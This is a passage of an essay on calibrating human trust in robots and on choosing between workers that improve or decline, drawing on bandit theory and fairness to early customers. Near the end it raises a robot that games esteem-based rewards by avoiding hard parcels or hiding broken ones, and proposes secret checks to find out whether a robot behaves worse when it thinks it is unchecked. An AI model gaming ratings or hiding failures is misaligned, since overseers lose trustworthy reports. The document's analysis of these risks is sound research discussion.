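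The Beta model also can't explain why people's estimates depend so strongly on the latest results. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared it with six other models, using the estimates 240 students made in the ship-classification experiments. One is the delta rule, which moves the estimate by a fixed share of each error and so amounts to exponential forgetting. Another runs a slow and a fast delta rule side by side and switches to the fast one when errors are large. In a third, nicknamed "if it ain't broke", people keep their estimate until they are convinced it is wrong, then change it in one jump, roughly as in change-point detection.

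These models describe what people do, but each would also be a sensible policy in some situations. A person who updates their trust in rare jumps will do well with a robot that changes only when its maker installs a new version, but badly with a colleague who gets a little more tired every hour.

### Whether failures should count for more

Giving failures extra weight looks like a bias, but it may be a sound response to unequal costs. If a success gains the supervisor an amount G and a failure loses her an amount L, relying on a robot with reliability *r* is worthwhile when r·G is more than (1 − r)·L, or

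r / (1 − r) > L / G.

In Guo and Yang's model, long-run trust in such a robot is

T = r·S / (r·S + (1 − r)·F),

where S is the weight of a success and F the weight of a failure. This is above one half exactly when r/(1 − r) is above F/S. So if failures cost 2.5 times as much as successes gain, a person who weights them 2.5 times as heavily, and relies on the robot whenever trust exceeds one half, makes the right choice every time. She uses every robot whose reliability is above about 71 percent.

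The same weights cause mistakes if she treats her trust as an estimate of reliability. Suppose the job needs 71 percent reliability and she compares her trust with that figure. She then counts the harm of failure twice and rejects every robot whose reliability is between 71 and 86 percent, although each is worth using. She will also carry her low estimate over to jobs where a failure does almost no harm.

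Uncertainty about the robot's reliability gives her another reason for caution, but this reason weakens as the record grows. If a robot that isn't changing succeeds in 900 of 1,000 tasks, she can be 95 percent sure that its reliability is above about 88 percent. Giving failures extra weight would keep her estimate too low however long the record became, so it seems better to consider the consequences of failure only when deciding what to do.

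A failure deserves extra attention if it points to a lasting fault. Dropping one wet box is little evidence of how the robot will perform tomorrow, whereas a cracked gripper will cause more failures. Change-point detection allows for this by raising the estimated probability of a change after an unexpected failure. But it also does so after an unexpected success, so a supervisor who looks only for signs of decline will miss improvements.

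### Results that nobody sees

All of these rules depend on seeing results, and a person's own choices can prevent her from seeing them. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analyse this problem mathematically. In their example, a machine recommends whether a doctor should perform a biopsy. The doctor also forms her own judgement, and she doesn't know whether the machine's is better than hers. She finds out which judgement was right only if she performs the biopsy, so she updates her belief about the machine only in those cases.

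Suppose a machine diagnoses patients better than a doctor does, and few patients are ill. While she trusts it, she performs a biopsy only when it recommends one. Many of these biopsies find nothing, and she counts them against the machine, but she never gives it credit for the healthy patients it correctly cleared, because she doesn't biopsy them. Her trust falls until she goes back to her own judgement. She then chooses whom to biopsy herself, so she gradually sees that the machine is better than she is, and her trust rises again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends.

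If the machine is worse than the doctor and many patients are ill, she can become permanently convinced that it is better than she is. This happens because most of the biopsies it recommends do find disease, while the patients it wrongly clears go home without a biopsy, so she doesn't see those mistakes.

Suppose a better machine detects 90 percent of ill patients and raises false alarms for 10 percent of healthy ones, while a worse machine has rates of 80 and 20 percent. The conditions in the proofs imply that a doctor with the better machine never makes up her mind if fewer than about 40 percent of patients are ill. A doctor with the worse machine may settle on the wrong answer if more than about 60 percent are. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* concludes that people who keep overruling a machine don't necessarily dislike algorithms.

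The machine in this analysis has a fixed quality. Missing results are more of a problem with a machine that learns, because its quality can change while nobody is observing it. Suppose the supervisor shelves the learning robot after its 70 successes in the first block, and its software keeps improving on data from other robots. She has no evidence of the improvement, but she can tell that her only score is getting old. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) describes a program whose estimate drifts back towards its starting point when there are few recent observations. By the same logic, the supervisor's opinion of the shelved robot should move back towards what she would expect of a similar robot she had never tried.

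Suppose she tries the robot again in the tenth block and it scores 97. If reliability drifts by about two points per block, the Kalman filter gives the new score 85 percent of the weight. Her estimate becomes 93, compared with 83.5 if she averages the two scores. One new block can therefore correct most of an outdated estimate, but she has to run it to learn that the robot has improved.

### Ways to keep trust calibrated

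A supervisor can collect the robot's answers without acting on them. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that, in their model, if the doctor follows only her own judgement and compares the machine's recommendations with what she finds, her belief about the machine settles on the truth, even though she checks only the patients she chose for biopsy. This works because the machine has no influence on which cases she checks. Similarly, a parcel robot could name a bin for each parcel while a person does the sorting. This tests whether the robot recognises parcels but not whether it can hold them, so the supervisor would need some real attempts too. She could also have someone check a random sample of parcels, including those that nobody has questioned.

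Test tasks with known answers provide feedback that ordinary work may not. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), before people could use a computer program's predictions to earn a bonus, they answered practice questions and learned after each one whether they and the program had been right. The ship experiments provide the best evidence that such feedback helps. Students who got it after every ship adjusted to changes in the adviser's reliability, though with a delay. The supervisor would have to repeat the tests as the robot changes, using new tasks if the robot can learn from the old ones.

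The tests should include some that the robot is likely to fail. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who had seen an automated aid make errors checked its advice more. It also proposes that people may learn less about judging for themselves from an assistant that is always right, because they stop checking. This proposal is theoretical, but seeing only successes prepares people poorly for a robot that sometimes fails.

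A supervisor who keeps separate records for each version of the software knows where to look for a sudden change. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), Dekarske, Bales and colleagues had 65 people direct a simulated robot arm that ran one of two algorithms. Gamma placed every item correctly and Echo misplaced half of them, and the screen showed which was running. In earlier work by the same group, names and colours like these were enough for people to keep consistent trust ratings for each algorithm. Without the names, someone who saw both equally often would see a robot that was right 75 percent of the time, which doesn't describe either algorithm. Separate records for each type of task are useful for the same reason, since a good average can hide a growing weakness with fragile parcels.

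Showing users how uncertain a machine is has had mixed results. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI system that withheld doubtful predictions and left those decisions to clinicians. This partly prevented the harm that wrong predictions did to treatment decisions. But when clinicians knew that the AI had withheld a prediction, they missed significantly more cases that needed action. They may have assumed that a withheld prediction meant the patient needed no action. If so, a message that the system is uncertain and the patient needs a careful look might work better than a blank space.

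A robot's owner can also display the uncertainty in its record. "93 percent reliable" implies more precision than 100 tasks can support. With "93 of the last 100 tasks, so probably between 86 and 97 percent", the supervisor can judge how far to trust the figure. The aim should be accurate trust, which may mean less trust. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) describes earlier research which found that robots that act to win as much trust as possible do their tasks less well.

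## When to accept early failures for the sake of later improvement

With an accurate estimate of current reliability, the supervisor can predict who is most likely to get the next task right. But her choice can also change how well the workers do later, because a robot that gets no work may never learn and a person who gets all of it may tire. She therefore has to compare plans for the whole series of tasks instead of assigning each task by current reliability alone.

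### Workers who change with use

Mathematicians call repeated choices of this kind bandit problems, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must keep deciding whether to play the one that has paid best so far or try another to learn more about it. In the standard problem, each machine's average payout never changes.

Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016), in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, replaced the machines with workers who may learn or lose interest. In their model, a worker's success on a task depends only on how many tasks that worker has already done, so a plan's total success depends on how many tasks each worker gets, not on the order. A plan's loss is the difference between its total and the total of the best plan someone could make if they knew in advance how each worker's success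 would change from task to task.

An older way to measure loss is to check, one task at a time, whether another worker would have done better. By that measure, a supervisor who always uses the fixed robot never makes a mistake, because the learning robot, having had no practice, would have only a 70 percent chance of getting each next task right. But if the job is long enough, she would have done better overall by letting the learning robot start and improve.

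Heidari and colleagues prove that if no worker gets worse, the best plan is to give all the work to one of them. If no worker improves, the best plan is to give each task to whoever would do best on it. The fixed robot never changes, so it fits both cases. If the choice is between the human and the fixed robot, the best plan over ten blocks is to use the human for the first five and the robot for the rest, which gives 915 successes. If the choice is between the two robots, the best plan is to choose one and keep it. The theorems do not cover a mixture of improving and declining workers. Heidari and colleagues also left open the case of workers who improve at first and then decline, as a robot might if it learned while its joints wore out.

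Workers who decline are easier to manage than workers who improve. A supervisor can try everyone once and then always use whoever did best on their latest turn. This rule loses at most one task's worth of success per worker, because she sees a decline as soon as it happens. If she applies it block by block to the human and the fixed robot, she gets 913 or 915 successes, depending on how she breaks a tie. *Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones* shows that when results also vary by chance, declining workers are no harder to learn about than unchanging ones. The rule fails badly with workers who improve. The supervisor would drop the learning robot after its first block and never try it again.

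### Why some loss is unavoidable

If nothing limits how workers can improve, no method of choosing among them works well. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) describes a worker who fails at everything for the first half of the job and then succeeds at everything, alongside others who always fail. Nobody can tell this worker from the others until it is too late to benefit.

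Researchers therefore usually assume diminishing gains, meaning that each improvement is no larger than the one before. The latest gain then limits all future ones, and Heidari and colleagues use this limit to calculate a worst and a best case for each worker. In the worst case the worker never improves again, and in the best case it keeps improving at its latest rate until it is perfect. Their method keeps trying the remaining workers in turn and drops one when its best case is no better than another's worst case.

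Suppose the job lasts 15 blocks, over which the fixed robot would achieve 1,350 successes. After three blocks, the learning robot's final total could be anywhere from 1,268 to 1,426, so the supervisor cannot yet choose. After six blocks, the range narrows to 1,369 to 1,410, so the learning robot is certain to finish ahead. If the job lasts only ten blocks, she cannot be certain which robot will finish ahead until the eighth. Real scores vary by chance, which widens these ranges, and robots that retrain on their own work sometimes get worse before they improve.

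Even with diminishing gains, some loss is unavoidable. Blum and Ravichandran give an example with two workers who both start at a success rate of zero and improve at the same steady pace. Halfway through the job, one stops improving at 50 percent, while the other continues to 100 percent. Over 1,000 tasks, the better worker would succeed about 500 times and the other about 375. A supervisor who chose the worse worker discovers this only at the halfway point. Her best option is then to stay with that worker, because a new one would have to start from zero and switching would reduce her total to about 250.

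In *Rising Rested Bandits*, Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024) prove that any method of choosing between two such workers will, for some pair, lose at least one success for every 64 tasks. A longer job does not help if the workers take correspondingly longer to show their differences. If the differences show early, the loss per task can shrink as the job gets longer, though chance variation in the results makes it shrink more slowly. In the easiest cases in the paper, when a job is eight times as long, the unavoidable total loss is still about four times as large.

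The choice is harder when the better worker takes longer to show that it is better. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2025), in *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, measure this by how many tasks the best worker must do before its average so far exceeds what any other worker would average over the whole job. The learning robot's average passes the fixed robot's 90 percent in the tenth block, which is two thirds of the way through a 15-block job but only a tenth of the way through a 100-block one. Their methods can begin with a trial period in which every worker gets a set number of tasks, whatever the early results. A bad start can keep people's trust low even while a machine improves, and a supervisor who commits to a trial period in advance is less likely to give up on a robot for that reason.

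### What the worst-case guarantees mean

The guarantees get weaker as the number of workers grows. Suppose a company must choose among 100 robots that start at zero, all but one of which stop improving after a tenth of the job. It can test at most ten of them for long enough to see whether they keep improving, so it will probably miss the best. Blum and Ravichandran use this example to prove that, with *k* workers, no method can guarantee, on average, more than 3/√k of the best worker's total, which is 30 percent for 100 robots.

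*Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits* (Li, 2026) gives a simple method whose guarantee shrinks no faster than this limit as the number of robots grows. With 100 robots, the company would pick ten at random, give each a twentieth of the tasks, and give the other half to whichever was performing best at the end of its trial. The method guarantees only about a seventieth of the best robot's total. With three robots, it amounts to picking one at random and keeping it.

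These guarantees are so weak because they must also hold for workers who start at zero and take the whole job to become good. The learning robot succeeds 70 times in 100 from the start, so no worker could do more than about 1.4 times as well. Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, show how much stronger the guarantee becomes when workers improve early. They assume that after *t* of *T* tasks, each worker has reached at least a share (t/T)^β of its final level, with β between 0 and 1. The best total that can be guaranteed then falls short of the best worker's total by a factor that grows as k^(β/(1+β)), where k is the number of workers. For 100 workers, leaving out constants, this factor is 10 when β is 1 and 4.6 when β is 0.5. The learning robot's curve over ten blocks fits a β of about 0.14, which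 gives a factor of 1.8.

The method in Blum and colleagues' paper needs a suitable value of β, which a company could estimate from earlier robots' learning curves. Li shows that when results do not vary by chance, another method does about as well without needing β. A supervisor with three workers has little use for either method, but it helps her to know that a worker who improves early is a safer choice than one who improves late.

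### The three workers by horizon

The table compares totals for jobs of different lengths if the learning robot stays at 97 and the fixed robot at 90 after the tenth block. The example does not include the human's performance beyond that block.

| Plan | 5 blocks | 9 blocks | 10 blocks | 12 blocks | 15 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 465 | 813 | 895 | – | – |
| Fixed robot only | 450 | 810 | 900 | 1,080 | 1,350 |
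| Learning robot only | 419 | 804 | 901 | 1,095 | 1,386 |
| Human for 5 blocks, then fixed robot | 465 | 825 | 915 | 1,095 | 1,365 |

If one worker must do everything, the human is the best choice for jobs of up to nine blocks. At ten, the learning robot is better by one task. If the supervisor can switch workers, the learning robot must instead beat the plan in the last row, which it ties at 12 blocks and beats from 13 onwards.

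The learning robot fails 34 more times than the fixed robot in the first three blocks. They fail equally often in the fourth, and the learning robot then fails 35 fewer times over the next six, so after ten blocks it has one fewer failure in total. It fails seven fewer times in each further block. The horizon for comparing them should therefore be the number of tasks the learning robot will actually do. If the company plans to replace it after eight blocks, its performance in the fifteenth is irrelevant.

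### Stakes and the chance that no improvement comes

Higher stakes favour the robot with the better start only if early failures do more harm than later ones. If every failure does ten times as much harm, the harm from the learning robot's early failures and the harm it later avoids both grow tenfold, so the break-even point stays the same. Early failures might do more harm if a new business could lose its first customers, or if nobody yet knew how to limit the damage. If failures in the first three blocks do twice as much harm as later ones, the learning robot needs 15 blocks instead of ten to overtake the fixed robot.

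If a robot injures someone in its first week, sorting parcels well for the rest of the year does not make up for the injury. For failures that later improvement cannot offset, the supervisor needs a limit that applies from the first task.

The calculation so far assumes that the learning robot is certain to improve. Suppose instead that it will either improve as in the table or stay at 70, and that the job lasts 15 blocks. If the supervisor can't change her choice later, she needs to be at least 89 percent confident of the improvement to prefer the learning robot to the fixed one. If she can switch to the fixed robot after three disappointing blocks, 63 percent is enough, because she can lose at most 60 successes. If she can switch and the job lasts 30 blocks, 30 percent is enough. So when the job is long and switching is easy, it can be worth trying a robot that probably won't improve.

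### Safe practice and staged delegation

Early failures do the least harm when they happen during practice. In *Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022) distinguish workers who change only when used from those who change as time passes. Their example of the second kind is a group of athletes who train in parallel, though only one can compete. The trainer can send whoever is currently best, because the others improve without competing.

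Safe practice lets the learning robot make its early mistakes before it does real work. Suppose it can practise on spare parcels while the human does the first five blocks, and learns as much as it would from real work. It then takes over at 95 percent reliability, and the total over ten blocks is 947, which is 32 more than the best plan without practice.

But practice is rarely as good as real work, because spare parcels may be drier, lighter or more alike than those customers send. If the robot learned half as much from each practice block, switching after the fourth block would still give 931, compared with 888 if it learned nothing. The supervisor should test the robot on real parcels before handing over the work, rather than assume practice has had its usual effect.

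A worker may also learn from another's work. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (Genalti, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) studies workers connected in a network, where using one also changes those linked to it. The paper proves that finding the best plan for arbitrary networks of improving workers is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. The problem is easy if the workers form separate groups and each task a member does improves the whole group. The best plan then stays within one group and always uses whichever member is currently best. If the learning robot could learn as much from watching the fixed robot as from working, the fixed robot would do the first three blocks and the learning robot the rest, for a total of 935.

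When practice cannot replace real work, the supervisor can still choose which work the robot does first. She might start it on sturdy goods that a person checks afterwards, then have only some of them checked, and add fragile goods later. If a failure with a sturdy parcel does four times as much harm as a success does good, relying on the robot is worthwhile above 80 percent reliability. If that ratio is 19 to 1 for a fragile parcel, the robot must be more than 95 percent reliable. The first stage still needs some variety, or the robot will learn little that helps with the next.

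### Trust given in order to improve someone

In 1960, H. J. N. Horsburgh wrote about therapeutic trust, which parents show when they lend a teenager the car in the hope of better conduct. It relies on what later philosophers call trust-responsiveness. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, describes this as a disposition to treat someone's reliance on you as a reason to be reliable. Philip Pettit offered a less high-minded explanation for why it works. People want others to think well of them, and someone who is trusted can keep that good opinion by being trustworthy.

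The human in the example is a better candidate for this than either robot. If the human's performance declines because they stop trying as hard, putting them in sole charge might persuade them to keep trying. If this kept them at 91 successes per block from the fifth block on, they would achieve 920 successes over ten blocks, more than either robot alone. If the decline comes from fatigue, the human needs rest, and more responsibility could make matters worse.

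The learning robot needs only experience to improve, so the supervisor's trust helps it only by making her more likely to keep using it. Part of the reasoning behind therapeutic trust still applies, because the parent and the supervisor both accept a risk now for a later gain. Both need some reason to expect improvement and must be able to withstand the failures. But a parent who follows the teenager in a second car shows distrust and may undo the good the loan was meant to do, whereas a supervisor can check every parcel without discouraging the robot. If she records what went wrong, her checks may help it learn. She therefore doesn't have to choose between helping the robot improve and protecting herself from its mistakes, as the parent sometimes does.

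Chen suggests that it may be more appropriate to trust an "AI ecosystem" that includes the companies, researchers and users as well as the machine. An early customer's trust could give a manufacturer's engineers a reason to fix faults quickly, which would be ordinary therapeutic trust. The customer should then judge the engineers' response separately from how much the robot improves by learning.

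### Robots that respond to being trusted

Chen proposes building machines that do respond to trust. Many learning agents choose actions to maximise a reward, a number that measures how well they are doing. Chen would make that reward depend partly on the esteem of the people who rely on the machine and of informed third parties. For example, lenders, economists and government agencies could rate the decisions of a system that scores loan applicants. Ratings from people who are themselves well regarded could count for more. Alternatively, the system could observe a trustworthy human credit scorer and infer what reward would explain that person's behaviour.

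Chen acknowledges that an agent may exploit a badly specified reward but thinks the proposal is still worth considering, since all such agents have this problem. But the problem seems especially serious here because esteem depends on what people notice. A parcel robot rewarded for good ratings could raise them by avoiding difficult parcels or hiding broken ones.

Chen rejects giving machines faces that people instinctively find trustworthy, because this makes people trust a machine without making it any more worthy of trust. A reward based on esteem should likewise be used only if it makes the machine more worthy of trust. Ratings meet that standard only if they track results that someone has checked, and in that case the designers could reward those results directly. Ratings may still be useful for qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether a loan decision was properly explained.

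A robot that seeks esteem is also not quite trust-responsive in Chen's sense, because it responds to people's opinion of its past work rather than to someone counting on it now. To be trust-responsive, it would need to know when people are relying on it and be able to take more care. For example, it might grip a parcel more slowly, or look at it twice, when nobody will check the result. Designers could test this by telling the robot that a person will check some parcels and not others, then secretly checking all of them. A trust-responsive robot would do at least as well on the parcels it was told nobody would check.

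### Who bears the early failures

The total number of successes doesn't show who benefits. Suppose each task in the example is a parcel for a different customer. Over 15 blocks, the learning robot successfully delivers 36 more parcels than the fixed robot would. But the 300 customers in the first three blocks have 34 more failed deliveries than they would with the fixed robot, while customers from the fifth block on have 70 fewer. The early customers could fairly object that the company is using them to improve a service for other people.

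Accepting early failures is easier to justify when the people who suffer them also benefit from the later improvement, as a shop that sends parcels every day would. It is harder to justify when a whole fleet shares what each robot learns, because later buyers' robots then benefit from experience that the first buyers supplied.

One argument for accepting early failures is that customers can consent to them. A company could tell customers that the robot is new and fails with about 30 parcels in 100, then offer a lower price or a human alternative. Customers need that figure to give informed consent, since the word "learning" on its own might lead them to expect better service. Their consent also doesn't cover others at risk, such as the recipient of a broken gift or a passer-by in the path of a thrown parcel.

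The company could also compensate early customers out of the later gains. In the first three blocks, the learning robot fails with 64 parcels, 34 more than the 30 the fixed robot would have failed with. If all failures cost the same, just under half of what the learning robot saves from the fifth to the fifteenth block would cover the extra 34. If the job ended after ten blocks, covering them would take almost the whole saving. But nobody can tell which failures were the extra ones, so the company would have to pay for all 64 or give every early customer a discount equal to the added risk. Money can replace most parcels, but it can't compensate well for an injury.

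Supervision can stop many of the failures from reaching customers. In the first block, a checker who caught two thirds of the learning robot's 30 failures would let ten through, as many as the fixed robot would produce with no checker. People inspecting circuit boards that a robot had already checked caught about two thirds of the defects it had missed. A checker who sees 30 failures in every hundred parcels may stay more alert than those inspectors did, but is likely to relax as the robot improves. Supervision also moves part of the burden of early failures from customers to the company, which pays the checker and will receive most of the later benefit.

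A minimum standard before release protects people who have neither agreed to the risk nor been paid for it. If the standard is the 90 percent that the fixed robot already achieves, the learning robot cannot serve customers until it reaches the level of its fourth block. If it can practise safely, the fixed robot can do the first three blocks in the meantime. The total is then 935, which is higher than either robot achieves alone, and no customer is worse off than with the fixed robot.

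The decision is hard when a robot can learn only from real work, because a strict standard would keep it out of use forever and later customers would lose an improvement that might matter a great deal to them. It seems reasonable to let such a robot start below the standard if its failures are repairable, a person checks its work, and the people affected have agreed. If a failure could seriously injure someone, the robot should meet the standard for that kind of failure before it starts work, even if it then never learns to sort parcels as well as it could.
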